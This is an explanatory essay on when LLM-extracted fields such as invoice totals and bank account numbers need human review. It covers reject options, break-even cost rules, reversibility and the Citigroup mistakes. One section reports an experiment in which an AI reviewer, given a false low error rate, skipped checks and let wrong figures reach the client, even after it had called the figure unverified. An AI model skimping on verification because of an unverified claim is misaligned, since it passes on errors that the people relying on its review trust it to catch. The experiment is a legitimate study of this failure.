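# Automation and human review in structured information extraction: which outputs can go unreviewed

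## What structured extraction produces and what a reviewer is asked to check

Structured information extraction turns a document, such as an invoice, court judgment, clinical paper or injury report, into a database record. The record has a fixed set of fields, and the schema lists those fields and the type of value each may hold. Clerks did this work by hand for decades. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, now do much of it. Whoever runs such a system has to decide which extracted values can be used unchecked and which a person should review before use.

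Take a short invoice. Harbour Paper, an invented supplier, bills a firm for 40 boxes of copier paper at £25 a box, adds 20% tax and prints its bank details at the bottom. With a schema of ten fields, a correct extraction looks like this:

| Field | Type of value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | text | Harbour Paper Ltd |
| Invoice number | text | HP-4471 |
| Invoice date | date | 3 March 2026 |
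| Due date | date | 2 April 2026 |
| Purchase order number | text, may be empty | (empty) |
| Currency | three-letter code | GBP |
| Tax | amount | 200.00 |
| Invoice total | amount | 1,200.00 |
| Supplier's bank account number | eight digits | 30718264 |
| Spending category | one item from the firm's own list | Office supplies |

The spending category is the only field that suppliers don't print, so the system has to infer it from the description of the goods and the firm's accounting rules.

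### Kinds of error

Ordinary software can check whether such a record has every required field, whether the date is a date, and whether the account number has eight digits. A record can pass all of these checks and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each returned value with an answer that people had written and checked. On 5,000 text records, the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records were right in every field. GLM-4.7, the most accurate model on individual values, got 83% of them right.

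The scoring was harsh enough to count "United States" in place of "American" as an error, along with a list in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The remaining 17% therefore overstates what a database owner would call wrong, and newer models may well do better. But even with partial credit for overlapping words, every model scored below 89%.

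What a reviewer must do to find a wrong value depends on how the error arose. The simplest error is a misread value, as when the system finds the invoice total but returns 1,280.00 instead of the 1,200.00 on the page. A reviewer can spot this by comparing the extracted value with the page.

A correct value in the wrong field is harder to spot than a value that isn't in the document. Suppose the system enters £1,000, the price before tax, as the invoice total. A hurried reviewer who searches the invoice for that number will find it and move on. *TEXT2DB* (2025), a study of extraction into existing databases, reports the same kind of confusion between a film's premiere date and its release date.

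Sometimes the system invents a value. Harbour Paper's invoice has no purchase order number, so even a plausible number in that field would be made up. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, but a model returned 25 to 35. That range was in the right format and looked sensible, but nobody in the meeting had stated it.

An omission leaves a field empty when the document contains the value, such as a bank account number. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington et al., 2026) scores omissions and inventions separately, because an omission loses true information while an invention puts false information into whatever uses the data next. Omissions are also laborious to check, because a reviewer has to look through the whole document to confirm that a field should be empty.

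The last kind is a misapplied definition. Suppose the copier paper was for a training course, and the firm's rules put course materials under "training". The system files the invoice under "office supplies", and nothing on the page contradicts it. *Optimising Human–Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in extracting from judges' sentencing remarks whether a victim or suspect was legally "vulnerable". The remarks seldom state this outright, so readers have to infer it and can disagree. In a milder case from *TEXT2DB*, a system gives the location of an earthquake's epicentre accurately but at a different level of detail from the one the database needs. A reviewer can judge fields like these reliably only if the written rule for them is clear.

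Many review screens ground each value, meaning they locate it in the source document and highlight the passage. This helps reviewers quickly catch a misread total. It helps much less with an omission, because there is no value to locate, or with a spending category, because the reviewer needs the firm's rules as well as the invoice.

### From wrong fields to wrong documents

In an invented example, a firm receives 1,000 invoices like Harbour Paper's every day, with ten fields each. Of those 10,000 values, 2% are wrong, or 200 a day. The ten fields include the spending category, which feeds the firm's internal accounts; the invoice total, which determines how much the firm pays; and the supplier's bank account number, which determines who receives the money.

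A 2% error rate per field produces a much higher error rate per invoice, because each invoice has ten fields. If errors occur independently, the chance that all ten fields are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The other 18% of invoices, about 183 a day, contain at least one error.

Real errors are not independent, so the true share of invoices with an error could be far from 18%. The 200 wrong values would affect only 20 invoices if they fell ten to an invoice, but 200 if each fell in a different one. The field error rate is 2% in both cases, but 20 invoices with ten errors each are much easier for a reviewer to deal with than 200 with one error each.

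Errors are likely to cluster within documents. A poor scan damages every field on the page. Fields also depend on one another, so a wrong supplier name can lead to a wrong accounting category. *Relational Deep Dive* (2025), a paper on running database queries over plain text, reports that errors are especially common where a document only implies a value, phrases it inconsistently or leaves it out, and some documents do this far more than others. A malformed output makes every field in a document fail together, and the share of valid outputs can vary widely between types of document. When Ferguson and colleagues ran six leading models of the time on 35 PDF files, about 90% of the outputs for sports results were valid, against 39% for research papers with long lists of citations and none for company financial filings, which used a schema of 369 fields.

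Errors can also repeat over time. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the system starts extracting the subtotal as the total, it may do so on every invoice from that supplier until somebody notices.

### Four ways to treat a field

The firm can do one of four things with a field.

1. Accept the extracted value without review.
2. Accept it, but draw an audit sample: accepted fields, picked at random, that a person checks in order to estimate how many errors are getting through.
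3. Send it to a review queue, where a person approves or corrects the value before it enters use.
4. Have a person enter the value from scratch, without the machine's suggestion.

A firm uses an audit, unlike review, mainly to measure how often the system is wrong on fields that nobody would otherwise look at. The audit corrects only the few errors that fall in the sample.

Reviewing a proposed value is faster than entering one from scratch, but it invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Butcher and colleagues cite a project in which a forensic psychologist needed over 600 hours to annotate 24 online chats by hand. Their own tool, which proposes values for a person to confirm, came close to the precision of manual work in much less time. However, two of the researchers did the confirming, and they had good reason to pay attention.

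Firms usually mix these treatments. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a blog post on invoice processing, describes clerks who approve some machine-filled invoices, correct single fields on others and redo the worst from the beginning. Firms commonly divide the work by confidence score, a number meant to track the chance that a field's value is right. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* lists confidence thresholds among the features of its document-processing service, to limit how many documents people review.

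### Machines that rejected what they could not read

This division of labour predates language models by half a century. In 1950 Bank of America asked SRI, a research institute, whether electronic machines could take over handling cheques. According to SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking*, optical reading worked in the laboratory but failed on real cheques, where cancellation stamps and endorsements covered the characters. The rates of errors, where the machine took one character for another, and rejects, where it gave no reading at all, became unacceptable. The engineers got round this by printing the characters in magnetic ink, which the machine could read through any overprinting. General Electric delivered the first 32 systems to the bank in 1959.

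Most organisations could not redesign the documents that reached them, so they had to accept some rejects. The National Bureau of Standards' 1961 survey, *Automatic Character Recognition*, explains that engineers could often set the reject threshold high enough for the machine to reject any character ambiguous enough to be misread. Several machines then in development displayed the rejected character so that an operator could type the correct one. The survey estimates that a $100,000 reader would still save money in an office with ten keying operators as long as it rejected no more than 20% of documents. It also notes that human copyists make erratic mistakes, such as skipping a line or swapping two characters, while a machine tends to repeat the same substitution, such as 8 for B, which makes its errors easier to find.

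Post offices did the same on a far larger scale. Hartley (2026) recalls in *Postal OCR System* that an experimental reader at the electronics company Philco in 1960 compared each printed shape with an electrical template and recognised a character only if the match exceeded a threshold. A demonstration won Philco a contract for machines that read addresses on envelopes. GAO's *Performing Remote Barcoding In-House Costs More Than Contracting Out* (1995) describes how the US Postal Service sent images of addresses its machines could not read over telephone lines to operators, who keyed them at about 750 an hour. The Service had first expected better machines to make this work unnecessary, but by 1995 it had dropped any end date and was planning for 23 billion letters a year. According to Govindaraju (2016), in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter*, the number of letters keyed by hand fell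 from 19 billion in 1997 to 2 billion in 2014, when the work still employed 1,600 people.

The 2000 US census applied the method to forms filled in by hand. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) describes software that rated each reading as high or low confidence, passed on the high-confidence data and left the rest for data entry workers to verify.

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated character recognition as an optimisation problem in which the aim is to make as few errors as possible for a given rejection rate. Pattern recognition researchers came to call the ability to reject a case a "reject option". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define it formally as a model that returns either a prediction or a special symbol meaning "rejected". They distinguish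 two grounds for rejection, ambiguity, as when two amounts on an invoice could each be the total, and novelty, as when the invoice is unlike anything in the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, called the same idea selective classification and reversed Chow's problem. In their method, the user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the system rejects as many cases as it must to meet that rate with high probability.

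### Counting what gets through

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the trade-off in using a reject option as one between coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and performance on those cases. In extraction, coverage is the share of fields that the firm accepts without human review, including any it later audits. Selective risk is the error rate among those fields. Both describe only the accepted fields, so the review queue needs separate measures.

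In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 extracted fields, 20 are wrong. The system accepts 800 without review, including 4 of the wrong ones, and sends the other 200 to a reviewer. The reviewer corrects 12 of the 16 wrong values in that group, misses the other 4, and changes one correct value to a wrong one.

| Measure | Definition | In this batch |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of fields accepted without review | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
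| Selective risk | error rate among the accepted fields | 4 of 800, or 0.5% |
| Detection rate | share of wrong values in the queue that the reviewer catches | 12 of 16, or 75% |
| False correction | a right value that the reviewer changes to a wrong one | 1 of 184 right values |
| Escaped error | a wrong value that enters use, reviewed or not | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

Five of the nine escaped errors were in fields that a person had reviewed. Sending all 1,000 fields to the same reviewer would not help. At the same rates, the reviewer would miss 5 of the 20 wrong values and introduce errors into about 5 of the 980 right ones, so about ten errors would escape and the reviewer would do five times the work. Reviewing every field could help at different rates, but a firm that has never measured its reviewers' error rates cannot know whether it would.

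The count of escaped errors gives a wrong spending category the same weight as a wrong bank account number, but whether either is worth checking depends on how much harm the mistake would do.

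## When checking a field costs less than the errors it prevents

Whether a field is worth checking depends on its error rate q, the reviewer's detection rate d, the cost r of checking one value, the cost R of repairing an error the reviewer catches, and the downstream cost c of an error that goes uncaught. All three costs can be measured in minutes of staff time, since a firm can convert lost money into minutes at its clerks' hourly cost.

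If nobody checks the field, an error occurs with probability q and costs c. The expected cost per value is qc.

If a reviewer does check it, the firm pays r every time. With probability qd the value is wrong and the reviewer catches it, which costs R. With probability q(1 − d) the value is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which costs c, just as if nobody had looked. The expected cost is

r + qdR + q(1 − d)c

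Subtracting this from qc gives the average saving from a check:

qd(c − R) − r

So checking pays when qd(c − R) is greater than r. Rearranging gives the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it prevents:

break-even q = r / [d(c − R)]

Of these quantities, c is the hardest to estimate. It is an average over all escaped errors, including those nobody notices, and it depends heavily on whether someone can undo the mistake. The formula also omits false corrections, which reduce the benefit of checking.

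### Three fields on one invoice

Suppose that at the firm with 1,000 invoices a day, checking a value takes half a minute (r = 0.5), the reviewer catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8), and repairing one takes a minute (R = 1). If a wrong spending category escapes, an accountant spends 2 minutes moving the entry later. A wrong invoice total takes 60 minutes of letters and refunds. A wrong bank account number counts as 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, once the firm includes the money it fails to recover.

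For the invoice total, the break-even rate is 0.5 / (0.8 × 59), or about 1.06%. The table gives the break-even rate for all three fields, along with each field's daily cost to the firm at system error rates of 2% and 0.5%.

| Field | c, in minutes | Break-even error rate | Daily minutes at q = 2%, unchecked / checked | Daily minutes at q = 0.5%, unchecked / checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending category | 2 | 62.5% | 40 / 524 | 10 / 506 |
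| Invoice total | 60 | about 1.06% | 1,200 / 756 | 300 / 564 |
| Supplier's bank account number | 3,000 | about 0.02% | 60,000 / 12,516 | 15,000 / 3,504 |

At a 2% error rate, the firm should check the total and the account number but not the category. At 0.5%, only the account number is still worth checking. Checking the category would save money only if the system got more than six in ten wrong, an error rate no firm would tolerate.

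The results are sensitive to r, which depends on what else the reviewer is doing. Much of the half minute is spent opening the invoice and finding the right place. If the reviewer already has the invoice open to check the account number, checking the total might take only 0.1 minutes. That would lower the total's break-even rate to about 0.2%, so the total would be worth checking even at an error rate of 0.5%. The category's break-even rate would fall to 12.5%, which is still far above 2%.

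The detection rate matters just as much. If a reviewer caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, every break-even rate in the table would double. The break-even rate for the total would rise to about 2.1%, so at a 2% error rate, checking the total would cost more than the errors it prevented.

### Chow's rule: reject the doubtful cases

The calculation so far treats all values of a field alike. Chow, whose work on character recognition goes back to 1957, gave a rule for deciding case by case in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The machine computes, for each possible reading of a character, the probability that it is the right one given the evidence. It accepts the most probable reading if that probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects the character for rescanning or for a person to inspect.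 The threshold t comes from three costs:

t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If a correct reading costs nothing, t is the cost of a reject divided by the cost of an error. For the invoice total that is 0.5/60, or 0.83%, so the system should accept a total only if it is at least 99.17% likely to be right. The break-even rate in the table is slightly higher, at 1.06%, because the invoice reviewer misses a fifth of the errors and takes a minute to repair each of the others. If the reviewer caught every error and repairs took no time, the two rules would be identical.

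Chow's 1970 paper assumes that every error costs the same and that every reject costs the same. That is reasonable within one field but not across a whole invoice, so a firm that applies a single threshold to all ten fields will check too many categories or too few account numbers.

Rejecting cases also has diminishing returns. Chow proved that the rejection threshold t equals the proportion of borderline cases that the machine would have got wrong. At a threshold of 1%, sending 100 more of these cases to a person removes about one error, since the machine had already classified the rest correctly. In one of Chow's examples, which has two overlapping classes of pattern, a machine that accepts everything gets 12.5% wrong. To remove all those errors, it has to reject 37.5% of patterns, two thirds of which it would have classified correctly.

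Choosing which of a field's values to check can save more time than checking all or none of them. At an average error rate of 0.5%, for example, checking all 1,000 invoice totals a day takes more time than it saves. Suppose the system can identify 100 totals, perhaps from poor scans, that each have a 4.1% chance of being wrong, while the other 900 each have a 0.1% chance. Checking only those 100 reduces the daily time spent on checking and errors from 300 minutes to about 156.

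This works only if the machine's estimated probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

*Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis* (Deming, 1989), gives a similar rule for factories that buy in parts. The rule compares k1, the cost of inspecting one part, with k2, the cost of taking apart and repairing a finished assembly that fails because of a bad part. The factory should inspect no parts if the share of defective ones will be below k1/k2 even in the worst batch, and every part if the share will be above k1/k2 even in the best batch.

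The saving from checking is proportional to the number of values checked, so a firm that checks a random tenth of its values gets a tenth of the saving, or loss, from checking them all. The firm should therefore check every value if the saving per check is positive and none if it is negative. Checking a random tenth can still be useful as an audit, and Deming insists that "no inspection" must never mean going without information.

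One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were defective, and replacing a bad one later cost 100 times as much as a test. The break-even defect rate was therefore 1 in 100, far above the actual rate. The tests wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, close to a tenth of the set's manufacturing cost.

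The rule makes the strong assumptions that a bad part always makes the assembly fail, that a good part never does, and that the factory tests every assembly before it leaves the plant. Extraction seldom has such a final test. A wrong spending category can stay in the accounts for years, and a wrong account number may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

Deming's rule also assumes that inspection finds every defect. This assumption matters in an example closer to data entry, from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 1 in 2,000. Clerks made at least one error in 1,000 transactions, so Deming concludes that the bank should check them all. But he also reports that a checker may find only half of such errors, or two thirds at best. If checkers find half,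 the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 1,000, which is the lowest error rate Deming gives for the clerks. Deming preferred to have two people do the work separately and a machine compare the results.

Sometimes quality varies so widely that nobody can predict which side of break-even the next batch will fall on. Deming calls this a state of chaos and recommends rules by Joyce Orsini. The rules call for inspecting everything if a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, they call for testing a sample of 200 and inspecting the rest only if the sample contains a defect.

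An error costs 4 times as much as a check for categories, 120 times for totals and 6,000 times for account numbers, so the three invoice fields fall into Orsini's three ranges. A firm that had just switched to a new extraction model and did not know its error rate could start by leaving the categories unreviewed, sampling the totals and checking every account number. It would not need Orsini's rules once it had measured the error rate and found it stable. In a stable process, sampling a batch adds no information about the rest of that batch beyond the long-run average.

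### When the reviewer chooses how long to look

In the invoice example, every check takes half a minute and catches 80% of errors, but a real reviewer can glance at a category and spend longer on an account number. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets the reviewer choose how long to spend on a check, and works out how that choice should change as the machine improves.

Lijo borrows the detection curve from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

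1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

The reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute. Suppose the chance that the draft contains an error still unfound has fallen to x. One more minute will find it with a chance of roughly x/κ, and finding it saves c − R. The extra minute is worth spending as long as x(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, or in other words as long as x is greater than

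κ / (c − R)

This is the break-even rate again, with κ in place of r/d. A draft whose initial error rate is below the break-even rate needs no checking. For any other draft, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its initial error rate to the break-even rate.

In Lijo's main example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is therefore 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the machine gets 10% of them wrong, but less than a minute if it gets 1% wrong.

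The reviewer stops checking when the remaining chance of an error reaches 0.85%, so 0.85% of drafts go out with an error whether the machine errs 10% of the time or 1%. A more accurate machine saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. Below that rate the reviewer doesn't check at all, and every further improvement in the machine reduces the errors that get through.

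The same arithmetic applies to the bank account number. If a half-minute check catches 80% of errors, κ is about 0.31 minutes and the break-even rate is about 0.01%. The reviewer should spend about 98 seconds on each number when the system gets 2% wrong, and about 72 seconds when it gets 0.5% wrong. At either error rate, about one wrong number would be missed every ten days. Half-minute checks miss four a day at the 2% rate. At that rate, the longer checks would add about 19 hours of reviewing a day but cut the total time lost to checking and errors in this field from 12,516 minutes a day to under 2,000.

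That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it relies on the curve continuing to rise towards 100%. A reviewer who misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 is likely to make the same mistake on a second look.

In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find reduces the number that get past review. Halving κ to 2.5 minutes would halve the break-even rate to about 0.42%, and the share of wrong drafts that get through would fall too. A firm that wants fewer escaped errors may therefore gain more from a better review screen than from a more accurate extraction model, at least while it still checks drafts.

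### The cost of trusting the machine too much

A reviewer has to act on a belief about the error rate, and the belief may be wrong. Lijo considers a reviewer who thinks the machine is m times more reliable than it is. This reviewer checks for less time and lets through m times as many errors. If the true error rate is high enough that the reviewer still does some checking, the expected loss per draft is

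κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 5 and m = 10, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but once the extra errors are counted, the firm has lost 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, thinking the machine is ten times less reliable than it is, wastes only about 7 minutes a draft on needless checking, so when in doubt, it is better to underestimate the machine's reliability.

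The same thing happens if a reviewer knows the true error rate but does not bear the consequences of an error. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who acts as though an escaped error wastes 60 minutes, when it wastes 600, will check only if the error rate is above 10%. A firm that pays reviewers per field they approve gives them a reason to act this way.

All these exact figures depend on five assumptions:

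- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the exponential curve.
- Repairs introduce no new errors.
- The reviewer tries to minimise total time, including the downstream cost.
- The reviewer decides in advance how long to look, and does not stop on finding an error.

A single field fits the first assumption well and a whole invoice does not. The model also has no false corrections.

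Lijo tested what happens without two of the assumptions. With detection curves of other shapes, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the rate of escapes changes as the machine improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the rate of escapes rises slightly as the machine improves, from 0.60% when the machine's error rate is 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. The finding about over-trust holds for any detection curve. Lijo proves that a reviewer who trusts the machine too much never spends longer on the work and never lets fewer errors through.

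A reviewer can't know the machine's true error rate without measuring it. Before a firm can safely stop checking, it needs a long run of audited drafts with no errors. A lower break-even error rate requires a longer run.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, using a task close to extraction. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data were collected. Lijo left some briefs unchanged and planted one wrong figure in each of the others, such as a number from the wrong period, from another company or with two digits swapped.

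The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run of 540 sessions.

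When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. It was in effect following Deming's rule, looking up either none or all nine lines in 96% of reviews, whereas the model predicts that checks lengthen gradually. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost nearly the same, 54% were full checks, and at 10% and above all were.

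Choosing between a full check and no check was not quite the best policy, since a partial check had some value. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Lijo estimated that at a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have beaten both a full check and no check, though only by about four minutes a draft.

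Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of them wrong, but told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the drafts. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Based on the minutes its instructions assigned to lookups and errors, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage per draft.

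The whole effect came from the reviewer looking up fewer lines. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. This gives firms that build such a pipeline a practical reason to leave untested accuracy figures out of the reviewer's instructions altogether.

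The smaller model made no errors of its own in 140 drafts, so Lijo had planted every error in the experiment. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Across the limits of one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error. Review brought no benefit where Lijo planted nothing. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither arrangement let an error through.

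The experiment covered one reviewer model on one kind of task and was too small to detect anything but large effects. The reviewer's instructions also stated the costs, which a clerk usually has to guess. Lijo draws no conclusions about people from the experiment. It also could not test the prediction that a better machine leaves escaped errors unchanged, because nine lookups found every planted error, so none escaped a full check.

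## How reversibility changes the cost of an error

The downstream cost c has three parts: the harm that builds up until somebody notices the error, the labour of undoing it and everything built on it, and the loss that nobody can recover. If harm builds up at a rate of h per day and the error goes unnoticed for T days, then

c = hT + U + L

where U is the labour of undoing the error and L is the average unrecoverable loss.

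For a wrong bank account number, c was 3,000 minutes. Suppose the firm's average invoice is for £1,200, like Harbour Paper's, and an hour of a clerk's time costs £20. The payment is worth 60 hours, or 3,600 minutes. If the firm fails to get the money back in three cases out of four, L is 2,700 minutes. Calls to the banks and the supplier take another 240. The remaining 60 come from leaving the supplier unpaid for ten days, at 6 minutes a day in reminders and delayed deliveries. L is nine tenths of the total, so the firm would gain far more from being able to recover its payments than from noticing its mistakes sooner.

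### One wrong digit in three places

Suppose the system reads Harbour Paper's total as £1,280 instead of £1,200. Many firms first put extracted values in a staging table, a holding area that no other system reads. A clerk who spots the mistake there can retype the number in a minute, before it does any harm.

If the firm has already published the number in a spending report, someone has to recalculate every sum that includes it, issue a correction and tell the report's readers. Some of them will have copied the figure elsewhere and will never see the correction.

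If the firm has paid the invoice, it has to ask for £80 back. Most suppliers would take it off the next bill, but a bankrupt one may never repay it.

Published errors can last a long time. In May 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told Congress that a single contract action was worth over $21 billion. It was worth about $74 million, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times summarizing a report by the department's inspector general. The inspector general blamed a dashboard that miscalculated contract values and officials who did not know contracting terms. Reporters were finding such errors within weeks. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) identified a contract listed at $44.8 billion that was worth about $85 million. The department did not send Congress a corrected list until April 2026.

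Some published errors stay online even after an auditor has found them. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, claimed to have saved $1.76 billion by terminating a military health contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the contract had not been terminated. Defense News (2026) reported that the claim was still online in July 2026.

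### Errors that cancel out and errors that do not

How much an error matters also depends on whether people use the values one at a time or added together. The firm's invoices average £1,200 and come to £300 million over 250 working days. Suppose 20 totals a day are wrong by £200, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. Most of these errors cancel when the totals are added, so after a year the sum will typically be off by about £14,000 (£200 times the square root of 5,000), or 0.005%.

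Suppose instead that the system leaves £200 of tax off each of 20 totals a day. Every error lowers the yearly sum, which ends up £1 million too low, or 0.33%. As the firm adds invoices, random errors become a smaller share of the sum, but this systematic error stays at 0.33%.

Errors that cancel out in the total still affect individual suppliers, since one who is underpaid by £200 gains nothing when another is overpaid by the same amount. Likewise, a wrong diagnosis code may barely change a national count of injuries but still mislead the doctor treating that patient.

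Random errors do not always cancel, even in a statistic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 injury reports describe burns, and a system filling in a yes-or-no field for burns gets 2% of cases wrong in each direction. It misses 2 of the 100 burns and wrongly records burns in 198 of the other 9,900 reports. The database then shows 296 burns, almost three times the true number.

### The 1-10-100 rule

Guides to data quality often skip these distinctions and quote the 1-10-100 rule. In its usual form, checking a record on entry costs $1, correcting it later costs $10, and leaving it wrong costs $100. Writers generally credit the rule to George Labovitz and Yu Sang Chang in 1992 and tend to repeat it without citing any measurements.

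Real ratios vary much more than the rule suggests. In Deming's two examples, an uncaught defect cost 100 times and 2,000 times as much as an inspection. Errors also don't always get harder to fix with time. *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) tested the equivalent belief about software on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Fixing problems in a later phase did not consistently take much more effort than fixing them soon after they arose. The study measured only U, the labour of the repair, and database errors may behave differently from software bugs. A firm should measure its own ratio before relying on someone else's.

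The rule's $1 and $100 are also easy to compare incorrectly, because the $1 is a cost per record and the $100 is a cost per error. If 5 records in 1,000 are wrong, checking all 1,000 costs $1,000 and prevents at most $500 of damage.

### The value of waiting

Delaying an irreversible step can be better than taking it now, even if taking it now would be profitable on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this for the decision whether to develop a natural area in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner who waits can learn more and still choose either way, whereas one who develops the area now cannot undo it. A calculation based only on today's averages leaves out the value of keeping that choice open. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

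Suppose Harbour Paper offers the firm a 2% discount, worth £24, for paying today, or 1%, worth £12, for paying in two days. The extracted bank account number has a 2% chance of being wrong, and confirming it with the supplier takes two days. Dealing with a wrong number takes 3,000 minutes of work, or £1,000, if the payment has gone out, and 10 minutes, or about £3, if the firm finds the mistake first.

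| Choice | Discount | Expected cost of a wrong number | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay today | £24 | £20 | £4 |
| Wait two days and pay without confirmation | £12 | £20 | −£8 |
| Wait two days for confirmation, then pay | £12 | £0.07 | £11.93 |

Paying today gains the firm £4 on average, so a firm that considered only whether to pay today would go ahead. Waiting for confirmation gains it nearly £12. The delay costs £12 in lost discount, but the chance to act on the supplier's answer, called the option value, is worth almost £20, the difference between the last two rows.

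The result depends on the payment being hard to recover. If the firm could always get the money back, a wrong number would cost only the 300 minutes of labour and delay, or £100. Paying today would then bring £22, so the firm should not wait. It also should not wait if the error rate were 0.5%, because paying today would bring £19. If the firm learns nothing in the meantime, waiting is a pure loss, as the middle row shows.

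### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Citigroup, an American bank, reversed one huge mistake within hours, while another led to two years of litigation. Staff entered both transactions by hand, so these were not extraction errors, but the colleagues assigned to check them missed both mistakes.

Citigroup mistakenly credited a customer's account with $81 trillion but reversed the error before any money left the bank. According to the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025), a sanctions screen had blocked four transactions totalling $280, meant for the customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. Reuters'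 *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) adds that a second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error. A third employee caught it an hour and a half after processing, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

The other mistake occurred while Citigroup was handling payments to lenders on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the mistake in detail. In August 2020 the bank meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest and move $894 million of principal into an internal account. Its software sent money out of the bank by default. To keep the principal in, staff had to set three fields, all listed in the manual, but the employee who entered the transaction set only one.

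The bank required three people to review and approve such a transaction. All three believed that one field was enough, so the two later reviewers saw what they expected on the screen. Before releasing the money, one of them got a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount. He expected the interest to go out, so he clicked "yes". The bank sent the lenders the full $894 million.

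The same employee found the error at about nine the next morning, while reconciling the previous day's payments, and the bank began sending recall notices that afternoon. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to return about $500 million. They had good reason to keep it, because Revlon looked insolvent and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A trial court ruled in 2021 that they could keep the money. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

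T was under a day in both cases, but the $81 trillion never left the bank's own books, while the $894 million went to people who could refuse to return it. The disputed money stayed recoverable because the trial court later barred the lenders from disposing of it while the case went on. Such cases are rare, but Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

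### Placing the human check at the action

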